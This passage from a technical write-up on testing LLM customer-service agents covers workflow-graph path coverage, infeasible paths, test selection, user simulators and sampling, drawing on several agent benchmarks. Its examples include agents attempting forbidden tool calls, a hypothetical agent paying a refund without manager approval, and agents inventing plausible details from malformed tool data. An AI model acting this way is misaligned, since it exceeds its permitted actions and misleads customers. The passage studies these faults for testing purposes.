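Suppose the shop adds a payout step after the customer says yes. Refunds up to $200 go back to her card, and larger ones go by bank transfer. The graph now has 14 branches, and counting backwards gives 9 paths without a retry. Two of these are infeasible because two steps test the same amount. One path pays a small refund by bank transfer, and the other has a manager approve a large refund that then goes to the card. Both consist of permitted moves, so no check of the graph's shape would detect the problem.

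To reject such paths, the search has to record the conditions on each path as it goes. When it takes the branch "up to $200", it records that the amount is at most 200. If it later tries "bank transfer", it adds that the amount must be above 200. No number satisfies both conditions, so the search abandons this path and all its continuations. For simple comparisons, it only needs to keep a lower and an upper limit for each number and a list of remaining values for each category. If conditions combine several fields, a general constraint solver can check them. A person still has to check conditions that depend on judgment, such as whether a customer sounds distressed.

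The tester can also use the surviving conditions to decide what fixture to build. If bank transfers started at $150 instead, the path "up to $200, yes, bank transfer" would be feasible only for orders above $150 and up to $200. A tester who used the $60 kettle for every small refund would never reach that path.

JourneyBench chooses its values with less context. Balaji and colleagues make a branch's condition true by adjusting the number in it by one, so a required credit score of at least 720 becomes a tool result of 721. Their published procedure handles each condition separately and doesn't compare conditions on the same variable, so the people who reviewed every path for logical consistency presumably had to catch any contradictions. The procedure also never produces a score of exactly 720, where an agent that confuses "at least" with "more than" would go wrong. If a condition has the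 form "A or B", the procedure makes both halves true, so no test shows whether the agent accepts one without the other.

A search that carries conditions along a path must account for facts that change during the dialogue. A failed lookup followed by a successful one is not a contradiction if the customer supplied a new ID in between, so the search must discard the conditions it recorded for the old ID. A customer might also return two items worth $350 in total, get the manager's approval, and then decide to keep one of them. If the shop allows this, the amount at the payout step may be $150, and one of the two "infeasible" paths can actually occur and should be tested.

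If infeasible paths stay in the denominator of path coverage, a suite that runs every feasible path through the workflow with the payout step still scores only 7 out of 9, or 78%. A reader can't tell from that figure whether the missing paths were impossible or untested. Branch coverage is unaffected in this case because each of the 14 branches lies on some feasible path. But if the shop sells nothing above $200, no test can reach three branches of the original graph (over $200, approved and denied), and branch coverage can't exceed 9 out of 12.

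Infeasible obligations should be removed from the list, but carefully, because each removal raises coverage without a new test. A suite that covers 6 of the 9 paths has 67% coverage, which rises to 86% once the tester removes the two impossible ones. A sensible rule is to keep the removed paths in a separate list, with the contradiction that rules each one out, so that someone can restore them if the shop's rules change. If a trajectory follows one of these paths, the agent has probably misread the amount at one of the two steps. The oracle should handle that error, and the trajectory should not count toward coverage.

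### Choosing which paths to run

After enumerating the feasible paths, the tester looks for the smallest set of them that satisfies the chosen criterion. This is a set cover problem, because each path covers some of the obligations and the chosen paths must together cover them all. No known algorithm solves all large instances quickly, but a greedy method that repeatedly picks the path covering the most uncovered obligations usually gets close to the smallest set.

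With at most one retry, the original refund workflow has 14 paths and 12 branches to cover. In this example, if two paths are equally good, the program chooses the shorter one, and if they are the same length, it chooses the one the search found first.

| Step | Path chosen | Newly covered | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not found, another ID, found, inside, over $200, approved, yes | all 7 | 5 |
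| 2 | found, inside, up to $200, no | up to $200; no | 3 |
| 3 | found, outside | outside | 2 |
| 4 | not found, gives up | gives up | 1 |
| 5 | found, inside, over $200, denied | denied | 0 |

The five paths that greedy selection chose are the fewest possible here, because each path can include only one of the five branches that end a dialogue (gives up, outside the window, denied, yes and no).

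The greedy method doesn't always find the smallest set. Suppose there are six obligations and three available paths. The first path covers obligations 1, 2 and 3, the second covers 4, 5 and 6, and the third covers 1, 2, 4 and 5. The greedy method picks the third path first because it covers the most, and then needs both of the others to cover 3 and 6. It ends with three paths when the first two would have been enough. If the longest path covers $d$ obligations, the greedy set is known to be at most $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1d$ times the minimum size. For the refund workflow, this gives a limit of 12 paths, which is of little use because there are only 12 branches.

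Branch coverage has an exact method that doesn't need a list of paths. It treats the test suite as a flow through the graph, where at least one dialogue must take each branch and as many dialogues must leave each decision as enter it. It then finds the flow with the fewest dialogues entering at the start. In the refund workflow, two dialogues must reach the confirmation, one to answer "yes" and one to answer "no". One of them can come straight from the amount check, and the other from the manager. The manager also needs a denial, so two dialogues go to the manager and three to the amount check. Another goes to the refusal of an old order, so four leave the lookup with an order found. Two leave it with nothing found, one to retry and one to give up. That makes six departures from the lookup, which require six arrivals. One arrival is the customer coming back with a new ID, so the other five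 must be dialogues entering from the start.

Standard network-flow algorithms find this minimum quickly even for large graphs. For graphs without loops, the minimum equals the size of the largest set of edges in which no two lie on the same path. The five ending branches are such a set, which is why four paths are too few. In the procedure with ten yes/no questions, the largest such set has two edges, so two dialogues are enough.

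The flow determines how often each branch occurs in the suite, but not which branches occur together. This matters for the fault described earlier, in which the agent uses a mistyped order ID after a retry and a manager's approval. The five dialogues listed there missed the fault, although they use every branch exactly as often as the five in the table above. The suite in the table catches it because the table's first dialogue combines the retry, the approval and the final yes. There are ten ways to split this flow into five paths, depending on which dialogue contains the retry and on whether the customer with the approved refund says yes or no, and only one of them reaches the fault.

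Greedy selection found it partly by luck. It favours long paths at first, which combine more steps, but the version of the first path that ends in "no" covers just as many branches. If the program had chosen that version, no refund call would have followed the retry and the approval. A tester who worries about a particular combination should add it to the list of obligations, since the greedy method works with any such list.

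Infeasible paths are another reason to prefer set cover. The flow method assumes that any route into a node can continue along any route out of it. With the payout step added, it might therefore produce an infeasible path in which a manager-approved $350 refund goes to the customer's card. Set cover avoids this by choosing only from feasible paths. If the greedy algorithm's set seems too large, an integer-programming solver can often find the smallest one for a few hundred paths.

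### Flowchart dialogues and reference trajectories

Researchers were listing the paths of conversational procedures before LLM agents were common, mainly to produce training data. In *End-to-End Learning of Flowchart Grounded Task-Oriented Dialogs*, Raghu, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) created FloDial, a collection of 2,738 dialogues based on 12 flowcharts for diagnosing car and laptop problems. They wrote about 110 outlines per flowchart, divided equally among its paths, and paid crowd workers to rephrase the lines. This produced 1,369 dialogues, and they made the other half by swapping rephrased lines between dialogues, which varied the wording but added no new paths.

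Raghu and colleagues say that this construction guarantees coverage of every path. But *Turning Flowchart into Dialog* (Zhan, Maruf and colleagues, 2023) found that the FloDial dialogues cover only 65% of the paths on average. The two statements are hard to reconcile, although both could be true if Zhan and colleagues used a reduced version of the collection. They worked with 1,789 dialogues on ten flowcharts, and they describe the 65% sometimes as the coverage of the dataset and sometimes as that of its training data.

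To fill the gap, Zhan and colleagues built PlanSDG, which lists all paths from the first question to the final advice by depth-first search and then uses a trained model to write several dialogues for each. A dialogue system trained on the original data picked the right flowchart entry first 83% of the time on flowcharts it had seen in training. On paths held out of its training data, it did so 60% of the time, and adding PlanSDG's dialogues raised this to 65%. The 83% and the 60% come from different splits of the data, so the gap between them is only a rough indication of how much the missing paths matter. Current agents usually read the procedure in their prompt rather than learning it from example dialogues, so their accuracy may drop less on unfamiliar paths. Still, a test suite limited to familiar paths would have considerably overstated that dialogue system's accuracy.

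The Python toolkit *Traxgen* (2025) generates the reference trajectories against which an oracle compares an agent's tool calls. It builds a directed acyclic graph from a structured description of the workflow, then uses a customer's data to determine the sequence of calls. This avoids relying on a language model to work out the correct sequence, which the model may get wrong.

The *Traxgen* page on PyPI, Python's public package index, describes the workflow format as an ordered list of all the tool calls that might occur, plus conditions that skip a call, change its parameters or end the sequence early. For the refund workflow, one condition would end the sequence with a refusal if the order is more than 30 days old, and another would skip the manager if the amount is at most $200. The retry loop doesn't fit this format directly, so whoever writes the workflow would have to write out each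 permitted attempt.

The format can also mark groups of calls that may occur in any order. In the documentation's example, an agent asked to suspend an employee account may ask for the type of suspension and the reason in either order. There are three routes, because the account may already be suspended, or the suspension may be temporary or permanent. Each route has two valid orders, so there are six acceptable sequences. An oracle should accept all six, but a tester probably needs only three dialogues, since the order of the two questions doesn't affect what follows. Counting each order as a separate path quickly becomes impractical, because a group of five such calls has 120 orders.

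In tests on simple, intermediate and complex workflows, Traxgen's output agreed with human-validated references and was more accurate than every language-model configuration tested, across two input formats and three prompt styles. Its average median speedup over the model-based methods was more than 17,000-fold, because a computer can evaluate a handful of conditions almost instantly. This figure excludes the work of writing a correct workflow description, which takes most of the effort.

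Traxgen computes a path from a customer record instead of enumerating paths, so its coverage depends entirely on the records it receives. It can generate records from specified frequencies, such as 70% of customers paying by card and 30% in cash. With realistic frequencies for the refund workflow, most trajectories would be for small, recent orders. A tester can combine the two approaches by enumerating the feasible paths, choosing a covering set, building a record for each path in the set and using Traxgen to compute the reference calls.

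### How benchmarks derive their cases

JourneyBench comes closest to enumerating a workflow graph. A language model generated ten candidate graphs, which then went through automatic checks and repairs to ensure that each had a single start, no unreachable nodes, no loops and no undefined variables. Five contact-centre staff reviewed the ten graphs for logic, coherence and difficulty, and only four passed every reviewer's check. Balaji and colleagues used three of the four, for online shopping, loans and telecoms.

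From every path they made one ordinary test case and two kinds of disturbed one. In some disturbed cases the customer lacks a required piece of information, and in others a tool fails. The reference sequence then loses the calls that can no longer happen. After removing duplicates, they had 703 cases. With the whole procedure in its prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.87 on the ordinary cases, 0.51 with a failing tool and 0.31 with missing information. That model is now old, but the pattern suggests that covering every path of the drawn graph may leave out the harder part of the job. The refund workflow, for instance, has no branch for a lookup that times out. (Balaji and colleagues call their tool-call score the User Journey Coverage Score, but it says nothing about how much of the graph the suite covers.)

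*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) builds its telecom tasks by combining small problems, such as a phone left in airplane mode. Each problem comes with functions that create it, tool calls that fix it and a check that the fix has worked. The problems are sorted into 15 groups, with any that exclude each other in the same group. A task takes at most one problem from each group, so contradictory combinations are never generated. A program then confirms that the complete set of fixes solves the task and that the task remains unsolved until the last fix.

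This produced 2,285 tasks, of which Barres and colleagues kept 114, chosen to balance the three kinds of customer complaint and the number of problems per task, which ranges from two to nine. Balancing these is a different goal from covering branches, and a balanced sample can still miss some. The risk may be small here, because they had a language model write the agent's policy afterwards, based on the tasks and their solutions. A company with an existing refund policy has to derive its tests from the policy instead.

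*AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the benchmark SOPBench, creates test cases by varying which of an action's required conditions hold. To schedule a driving test, for example, the customer must be old enough, be eligible for the test and have chosen a valid time slot. A language model writes a matching request and database for each case, and a program runs the case to confirm the expected result. The benchmark has 663 cases for 78 actions in five domains, made at an average cost of 1.4 cents each. It uses a directed graph only to check that the agent carried out the required verifications before acting, since an agent could reach the right decision by guessing.

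Varying the conditions can produce cases that path coverage would not require. Three true-or-false conditions have eight combinations, but if the agent checks them in order and stops at the first failure, the workflow graph has only four paths. In the refund workflow, a $60 order and a $350 order that are both too old follow the same path to the same refusal, so a tester needs only one of them for full path coverage. But an agent that sends every large order to the manager before checking the date would handle the $60 order correctly and the $350 order wrongly.

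## Turning a path into a dialogue that follows it

A dialogue follows a chosen path through the workflow graph only if the user simulator, the data, the tools and the agent all behave as the path requires. The first path that greedy selection chose for the refund workflow has seven branches and combines a retry, a manager's approval and a final yes. To exercise this path, the user simulator must give a wrong order ID, correct it when asked, and accept the refund at the end. The order data must contain a recent purchase over $200, and the manager tool must return an approval. The agent must also follow the path, for instance by asking for another ID after the failed lookup instead of closing the conversation.

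If each of the seven branches on this path came out as planned in 95% of dialogues, independently of the others, only about 70% of dialogues would follow the whole path ($0.95^7 \approx 0.70$).

### Fixtures and mocked tools

The fixture controls the branches that depend on data. For this path, the tester creates a customer with order 5120, a $350 armchair bought 12 days ago, and ensures that no order 5210 exists, so that the customer can plausibly swap two digits. The test also needs a fixed date, because otherwise the armchair will be too old in three weeks and the test will follow the refusal branch. Some procedures also involve waiting. In *CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents through simulated dialogues, a virtual clock jumps ahead when the conversation has to wait, for example for a review in progress. The simulated shop then produces any events that are now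 due.

Tests should not pay out real money, so testers usually replace the real tools with mocks, which accept the same calls and return prepared results. The simplest mock returns its results in a fixed order, with "not found" for the first lookup and the armchair for the second. This produces the intended branches whatever ID the agent sends, so if the agent repeated 5210 in its second lookup, the mock would still return the armchair and the mistake would go undetected. A better mock searches the fixture for the ID it receives. The refund mock should also record the ID in each call, because in the order-ID fault the agent makes a normal-looking refund call with the mistyped number.

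Laskar and colleagues used a language model to write the tool results in their customer-support tests, which involve 281 tools. For each call, the model receives the tool's format, the agent's arguments, the simulated state and the conversation so far. The surrounding software checks the arguments, caches results and can inject failures. Generating results this way is much less work than programming a small database for every tool. For path coverage, though, a tester should probably fix the values that decide a branch (here the date, the amount and the manager's answer) and leave only details such as the armchair's colour to the model.

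### Scripted, simulated and steered customers

The simplest way to supply the customer's side is to write all her messages in advance and send them in order, whatever the agent replies. Such a script needs few resources and is identical in every run, so it is good for comparing two versions of an agent. It works as long as the agent asks the expected questions in the expected order. If the agent instead asks for an email address before looking up the order, the next scripted message might be "Sorry, I meant 5120", which answers a question the agent hasn't asked. The trajectory reliably shows where the agent first left the expected path, but after that it mostly shows how the agent handles messages that don't fit the conversation.

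Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, script part of the agent's side too. In one example, the agent is an assistant for drivers. A mocked language model first greets the driver, calls the tools for vehicle and customer data, and reports that everything is fine. The real model takes over when the driver asks for winter tyres next Monday, and the test checks that it lists the available appointments and books the right one.

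Scripting the earlier turns lets the tester test a chosen branch, however hard it is to reach. But the scripted turns don't show how the real agent would behave. A tester who scripts the refund agent up to the manager's approval learns whether it then asks the customer for confirmation, but not whether it would have consulted the manager. The branches before the switch to the real agent therefore shouldn't count as covered. The script must also include any earlier mistakes that matter, because an agent can't confuse two order IDs if the scripted history contains only one.

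A live simulator can react to what the agent says. The tester gives it a goal and some facts to reveal when the agent asks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, the test program replays the customer's opening message word for word, and a language model writes up to ten further messages from a fixed set of facts. The simulator gets information about tool errors only if the agent mentions them or the tester has put them in its instructions. *FloCA* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that follow troubleshooting flowcharts, gives the simulator only what the user has observed or already tried, plus an example dialogue to make its wording natural.

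If the agent unexpectedly asks for an email address, such a simulator can answer and carry on, so the test can show whether the agent returns to the path. But a goal doesn't determine a path. A simulated customer who wants a refund and knows her order ID will probably give the right ID immediately, so the conversation will miss the retry branch. The tester can tell her to give the wrong ID, 5210, first and correct it only if the lookup fails, but a language model may skip that instruction or follow it at the wrong moment.

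A steered simulator gets its instructions from a controller (ordinary software or another model call), which tracks the dialogue and releases each instruction when it becomes relevant. In the example from *CARE*, the customer first says only that her order hasn't arrived. The agent looks it up and tells her that the system lists it as delivered. The controller then instructs the simulator to deny having received the order, and the agent's handling of that denial is the decision under test. Because the simulator doesn't have this instruction at the start, it can't give the denial away in its opening message.

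In *ARGUS* (2026), the controller keeps the simulated customer's tasks on a stack. When the agent asks a question, the controller adds a small task on top and removes it once the customer has answered. It removes a main task only when the agent clearly states that it has completed the action, not when the agent promises to do it or says the request is being processed. This should prevent the customer from thanking the agent and ending the test when the agent has only promised a refund.

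When the agent leaves the path, a steered simulator can wait, answer the unexpected question, or stop the test and record the departure. It could also lead the agent back, but this is risky because the dialogue may then follow the path only thanks to a hint that few real customers would give. For example, the simulated customer might see that the agent is about to pay without confirmation and remind it to ask her first. It is probably best to let the customer react only to what she can see, and to record every intervention so that the oracle can take it into account.

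A goal and a few facts are usually enough for paths that depend mostly on data, such as the refusal of an old order. Steering is worth the effort when the customer has to do something unhelpful at a particular moment, as in the retry loop.

### Reaching a branch and behaving correctly there

Kohl and colleagues capture trajectories with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Each turn (one customer message and the agent's response) produces a trace, which contains a separate entry, called a span, for each model call, memory access or tool call. All traces from one conversation share an ID, so a program can reassemble the whole trajectory.

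This record serves two purposes. For coverage, a program searches it for a witness, such as a manager's denial. The oracle then decides whether the agent's behaviour was correct. The two results can differ in either direction, as in these four possible outcomes of a test that aims for a manager's denial of a $350 refund:

| What happened | Denial covered | Agent correct |
|---|---|---|
| The manager denies the request and the agent tells the customer | yes | yes |
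| The manager denies the request and the agent pays anyway | yes | no |
| The agent pays without asking the manager | no | no |
| The customer asks about a $60 order instead and the agent refunds it properly | no | yes |

The last two outcomes look the same in a coverage report because both leave the denial uncovered. But skipping the manager is a serious fault in the agent, whereas a customer asking about the wrong order is a fault in the simulator, which the tester should correct before trying again.

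In τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues let an oracle check the final database, specific conditions on the final state, plain-language statements about the conversation, information that the agent had to tell the customer, and expected tool calls. Kohl and colleagues mainly check tool calls and their arguments. When a driver reports a new phone number, for example, their test requires an update call with the right customer ID and number. The same check works if the driver writes in German or Chinese, because the tool call stays the same.

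Their evidence that such tests save time is qualitative and comes from their own developers' experience. They also report 96% test coverage for part of the driver assistant, but this figure is code coverage of three Python files.

Zou and colleagues measured separately how often an agent reached the correct end node of a flowchart and how often it visited all the required nodes in order. The gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.1 with a retrieval system, an outlier that reached the right end in 87% of dialogues but covered the full path in only 7%. GPT-5, reading the flowchart as text, scored 87% and 79% on the same two measures. For refunds, an oracle should at least check that an approval comes before any payment over $200 and that the customer agrees before every payment.

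### From obligations to tests in systems of several agents

Kahani and Bagherzadeh automated the whole process for multi-agent systems, from extracting a graph to running the tests. The nodes in their typed graph are agents and tools. An edge can mean that an agent may use a tool, must not use a tool, or may hand the conversation to another agent.

Four coverage criteria follow from this. Tests must reach every agent, exercise every permitted tool use, challenge every forbidden one and exercise every handover. Kahani and Bagherzadeh illustrate the criteria with an airline example from OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents. A triage agent passes customers to an FAQ agent or a seat-booking agent, each of which has one tool and can pass the customer back. The tests must therefore cover three agents, two permitted tool uses, four forbidden ones and four handovers, for a total of 13 obligations.

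A program turns each obligation into a witness objective, which is a formal request for evidence, such as "the triage agent hands over to the seat-booking agent". A language model then writes a customer message that should produce this evidence without naming any agent or tool. The test program sends the message to the agents and checks only whether the trace contains the evidence, however plausible the message sounds. If the evidence is missing, the model writes another message based on what happened, up to five attempts in total.

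One handover took four attempts. A general assistant was supposed to pass the customer to a Spanish-speaking one if she preferred Spanish. In the first message, written in Spanish, the customer asked for help translating a paragraph, and the assistant replied in Spanish instead of handing over. In the second, she asked for an explanation in Spanish and for a transfer if her own Spanish wasn't good enough, and the assistant answered in English. In the third, she wrote that she was more comfortable using Spanish, but the assistant again replied in Spanish. In the fourth, she asked for a reply in Spanish or a connection to someone who could help in Spanish, and the assistant handed her over.

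Kahani and Bagherzadeh present this as a success for runtime feedback, and the feedback did help the test reach the edge. But the third message already met the condition for the handover, so the assistant arguably made a mistake by not handing over then. The procedure treated the missing handover as a weakness of the test and changed the message until the assistant complied. A tester who uses such a loop should keep the failed attempts and pass them to the oracle. Otherwise, the loop will filter out some of the faults that the test was meant to find.

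The main experiment covered ten workflows with 403 obligations:

| Obligation | Number in the graphs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reach an agent | 49 | no separate result reported |
| Permitted tool use | 65 | 45 exercised (69%) |
| Handover | 41 | 31 exercised (76%) |
| Forbidden tool use | 248 | 23 attempts provoked (9%) |

The higher counts given earlier, 54 of 75 permitted tool uses and 36 of 48 handovers, come from the paper's abstract. They are inconsistent with the rest of the paper, because adding the totals of 75 and 48 to the 49 agents and 248 forbidden tool uses gives 420 obligations instead of 403. The figures in the table match the graphs and the results for the individual workflows.

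In the row for forbidden tool use, the experiment counted only attempted forbidden calls, although the criterion's definition would also count a recorded refusal, since it shows that the ban was tested. The 23 attempts are therefore faults found, and a system that never attempted a forbidden call would score zero. In one financial research workflow, for example, asking for a complete answer including verification could lead the planning agent to call a verification tool itself. In all ten workflows, the forbidden pairs are all the combinations of agent and tool that the developers had not permitted, so some may be combinations that nobody had thought about.

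Distance explains part of the missing coverage. In four small workflows, every permitted tool was at most one handover from the agent that receives the customer, and the tests exercised all seven tool uses. Targets two handovers away often failed. Each test consists of one customer message, which has to persuade two agents in a row to pass the customer on, and there is no second message to correct the course. Suppose a message persuades each agent half the time. Five independent attempts then succeed at least once with a probability of 97% for one handover, but only 76% for two:

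$$1 - 0.5^5 \approx 0.97, \qquad 1 - (1 - 0.5^2)^5 \approx 0.76.$$

Feedback should work better than independent attempts, but the model that writes the messages isn't told the route to the target. Kahani and Bagherzadeh suggest giving it the route in future versions. Overlapping roles caused other misses, because a coordinating agent with two similar specialists may reasonably choose the one that the test wasn't meant to reach.

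Of the 20 missed tool uses, 11 came from a single investment workflow. Many of its supposed tools were handovers that the test program couldn't call as ordinary tools. No customer message could have covered these, so they were effectively infeasible obligations. The 69% therefore probably understates how well the method works on feasible ones.

The study is limited because Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each test series only once and used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, both to write the messages and to play the agents. Most of the workflows are demonstrations or research projects. They also mocked the tools, so the results show which tools the agents tried to use, but not whether the tools would have worked. The tests took about 11 hours to run, almost half of it for one workflow with 12 agents.

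A test can cover an edge without detecting that the agent made up part of its reply. In a smaller experiment, Kahani and Bagherzadeh made the tools in the airline example return malformed data. The agents passed because they called the right tools, didn't crash and gave the customer a proper reply. But some replies contained plausible information that the agent had constructed from the malformed data, which the check wasn't designed to detect.

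Their graph also describes who may do what, but little about the order of steps or the conditions for them. If the refund agent were part of such a system, the first $60 refund would cover the edge between the agent and the refund tool, and the tests could reach full coverage without including a case where a manager denies a refund.

### Dialogues derived from real support calls

Laskar and colleagues started from conversations instead of a graph. They took about 350,000 transcripts from 30 companies in ten industries and had a language model extract the steps that human agents followed. They grouped similar sequences into 858 clusters, and a model wrote a procedure for each cluster from up to ten transcripts. Automated quality checks reduced the procedures to 130, and experts kept 80. One covers rescheduling a service visit. The agent must verify the caller before revealing the appointment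 and must not promise an exact arrival time.

For each procedure, a model wrote scenarios with a customer's goal, a starting state, the expected tool calls and criteria for success. Each scenario also gives the customer a name, account details and a manner, such as vague or frustrated. One model plays this customer and takes turns with another that plays the agent, while mocked tools return results for the agent's calls. The instructions forbid writing the whole dialogue in one go. A dialogue written that way would only show what a model predicts an agent would do, and the simulated customer would never have to respond to anything unexpected.

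In the evaluation, the same simulator (Gemma 4 31B) talked to all 17 models under test. It had no tools, so any tool call in a trajectory must have come from the agent. This precaution is also useful for coverage, because a simulator that could call the refund tool might accidentally create a witness.

The final selection is less suitable for measuring coverage. From 1,800 candidate scenarios, Laskar and colleagues chose 500 in which GPT-5.5 could produce the conversation, after another model had rated the results. This removes broken scenarios, but probably also valid ones that were too hard for GPT-5.5. If the difficult scenarios are concentrated on a few branches, those branches may disappear from the benchmark. Laskar and colleagues don't report which branches of the 80 procedures the remaining scenarios reach, and finding out would require drawing the graphs.

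The gap between the rule-based check and the judge models was even larger for the small model Ministral 8B than for GPT-5.4, with pass rates of 86.8% from the check and 10.8% on average from the judges. The judges also disagreed with each other. For example, GPT-5.4's pass rate was 33.8% according to GPT-5.5 but 58.6% according to Gemma 4 31B. Average agreement across all pairs of judges was 0.524 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In the refund workflow, ordinary code can settle most questions, such as whether the approval came before the payment. It is better to use a judge model only for the rest, such as whether the agent explained a refusal clearly.

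### How often simulated customers depart from their instructions

Published error rates for user simulators range from about 1% to 40%, largely because researchers count different things. Reviewers for *AppWorld-UL* (2026) judged 4 of 312 individual responses wrong. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), annotators found errors serious enough to prevent success in 4 of 194 dialogues, not counting minor inconsistencies. Barres and colleagues reported an error rate of 40% for the retail customers in τ-bench, with critical errors at 12%. In *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025) split each customer's goal into parts and found that the simulators failed on 10% to 40% of them. The simulators were open models that are now old, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

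The low figures are reassuring for ordinary benchmarks, but path coverage is more demanding. If a customer is instructed to mistype her order ID first but gives the right one immediately, she will still get her refund. An annotator may well call this error harmless, even though the dialogue has missed the retry branch.

Errors can also favour the agent, so *SEATauBench* (2026) separates critical errors that wrongly help the agent, for instance by giving it information that the customer should have withheld, from those that hinder it. Errors that hinder the agent can make it look much worse than it is. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) translated and corrected the τ-bench tasks for Japanese and used a judge model to find the cause of each failure. When GLM-5.2 played both the agent and the customer in the retail tasks, the judge attributed 36 of the 63 failures to the simulated customer,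 23 to the agent and 4 to the evaluation itself. In telecom, it attributed only 2 of 6 failures to the customer.

Sometimes the instructions are flawed. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the original airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the customer had several payment cards but no instruction about which to use, so the agent passed only if it happened to pick the expected card.

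Simulators mostly fail by departing from their instructions or stopping too soon. In about 50 conversations that Mehri and colleagues examined by hand, a third of the failures were confusions, such as returning two items when the customer should have returned one and exchanged the other. Another 23% were contradictions, such as inventing credit card details that the customer didn't have, and 21% were dialogues that ended too early or went on until the limit. In *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), a benchmark for agents that search medical records, simulations were most often repeated because the user left out a required condition (41.8%) or ended the conversation before revealing everything (19.5%). Having a model check and correct the messages helped only partly, because fixing one error often introduced another.

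Some corrections are simple. In *BizAgentBench* (2026), simulated customers broke the rules of the interaction in 4 of 50 tasks, for example by giving several approvals at once. The violations stopped after the developers spelled out the order of the customer's actions and when to let the agent continue. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), where the simulated user asks a coding agent for help, revising each message before sending it raised the share of flawless dialogues from 82.5% to 97.5%.

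Another approach is to reduce how much the simulator has to make up. In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the simulated customer has a mocked phone and checks its status when the agent asks. The simulator's error rate was 16% in telecom and 40% in retail, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

*Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (Teja, Talur and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for path coverage. Simulators were given 500 plans for booking trips, each 11 to 38 steps long. A typical plan says to try certain train times in order, switch to a taxi if none is available, and book a restaurant for a time that depends on the arrival. A prepared script decided which bookings succeeded. A dialogue counted as a success only if the simulator made every request in the right order with the right details.

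With a terse assistant, the open model Qwen3 235B followed 72.6% of the plans exactly. Teja and colleagues then tried four ways of helping it remember:

| Help for the simulator | Plans followed exactly |
|---|---|
| None | 72.6% |
| Repeat the whole plan at every turn | 64.2% |
| Keep a written summary | 80.0% |
| List which options it has tried and which remain | 35.0% |
| Record attempts and their results, then decide the next action | 93.2% |

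Listing the options worked so badly because the list didn't show whether the last attempt had succeeded. In half of the dialogues, the simulator booked a taxi and then kept asking for the remaining car models. On the refund path, the equivalent customer would keep giving new order IDs after the agent had found her armchair.

The best method adds a few lines of notes before each message and needs no training, but it requires a capable model. It raised the score of DeepSeek V3.1 from 84.6% to 97.4% but lowered that of the much smaller Qwen3 32B from 25.2% to 16.8%. Even with the notes, accuracy fell as the plans grew longer. In earlier work on a similar idea, Mehri and colleagues improved the simulator's success rate by up to 5.4 percentage points by showing it an updated list of its goals. Training it on dialogues produced this way, followed by reinforcement learning, improved the rate by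 up to 14.1 points.

Teja and colleagues also found that the simulator's accuracy depends on how the agent writes. Without notes, the Qwen3 235B simulator followed 62.8% of the plans when the agent said only which task had succeeded or failed, and 92.8% when the agent repeated the details of each attempt, which served as a memory for the simulator. With notes, it followed between 90.6% and 96.0% of the plans across all five writing styles.

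A tester could easily misread such an effect. Suppose a new version of the refund agent replies "I can't find that order" instead of "I can't find order 5210". The simulated customer might then lose track of which ID she has tried, and coverage of the retry branch would fall even though the agent handles it as well as before. When coverage changes after an update, it helps to check whether the customer or the agent left the path first.

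Making simulated customers follow instructions better doesn't make them realistic. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated and human users and found that the agent was responsible for 48.9% of failures with simulated users but only 24.5% with humans. One likely reason is that simulated users follow their instructions more precisely and adapt more readily to the agent. This helps a tester reach a chosen branch, but the success rate in such dialogues may be a poor predictor of how the agent would perform with the shop's real customers.

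## Sampling trajectories and balancing them across intents

A tester can easily run all 14 paths through the refund workflow that contain at most one retry. But a long onboarding procedure may have thousands of paths, and a company's agent usually handles many intents, each with its own graph. The tester then has to sample paths, and the sampling probabilities determine how often a rare event, such as a manager's denial, appears.

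### Four ways to draw a path

Traffic sampling follows the rates among real customers, so only 0.39% of refund dialogues contain a manager's denial.

An equal-branch walk ignores these rates and gives every outgoing branch of the current node the same probability. The lookup then succeeds half the time, and half of the failures lead to another attempt. If $f$ is the probability that the agent eventually finds an order,

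$$f = \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = \tfrac23.$$

For a denial, the order must also be recent and cost more than $200, and the manager must say no. Each of these three conditions has a probability of one half, so the chance of a denial is $\tfrac23 \times \tfrac18 = \tfrac1{12}$.

A uniform draw gives every complete path the same probability. One of the seven retry-free paths contains the denial, so the chance of drawing a denial is 1 in 7. Allowing retries doesn't change this figure, because each further attempt adds seven paths, one of which ends in a denial.

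A walk can also favour the nodes that earlier dialogues visited least, so its probabilities change after every step. With the rule used for the ALMITA test set, described below, the chance of a denial starts at about 8% and settles at about 7%.

| Distribution | Chance of a denial | Average dialogues per denial |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic sampling | 0.39% | 256 |
| Equal-branch walk | 8.3% | 12 |
| Uniform draw over paths | 14.3% | 7 |
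| Walk favouring less-visited nodes | about 7% | about 14 |

Gaudel, in *Counting for Random Testing*, judges a sampling method by the item it is least likely to reach. If one test reaches that item with probability $p_{\min}$, then $N$ independent tests reach it at least once with probability

$$1 - (1 - p_{\min})^N.$$

No branch in the refund workflow is rarer than the denial, whether a tester samples dialogues from traffic, with the equal-branch walk or uniformly over the 14 paths. To reach the denial with 95% probability, the tester needs 765 dialogues from traffic, 35 from the equal-branch walk or 20 from the uniform draw. The same number of dialogues is less likely to cover all 12 branches, because the sample could also miss other branches.

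### Drawing every path with the same probability

A random walk that chooses each branch with equal probability favours paths with few decisions. *Uniform Random Sampling of Traces in Very Large Models* (Denise, Gaudel and colleagues, 2006) illustrates this with a small graph that has ten possible traces. The walk follows one trace half the time and another about 3% of the time, whereas uniform sampling gives each trace a 10% chance.

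A tester can draw uniformly without listing the paths. The draw uses the counts from the section on enumeration, where $P(v)$ is the number of ways to finish a dialogue from node $v$:

1. Calculate $P(v)$ for every node, working backwards from the ends.
2. Begin at the start node.
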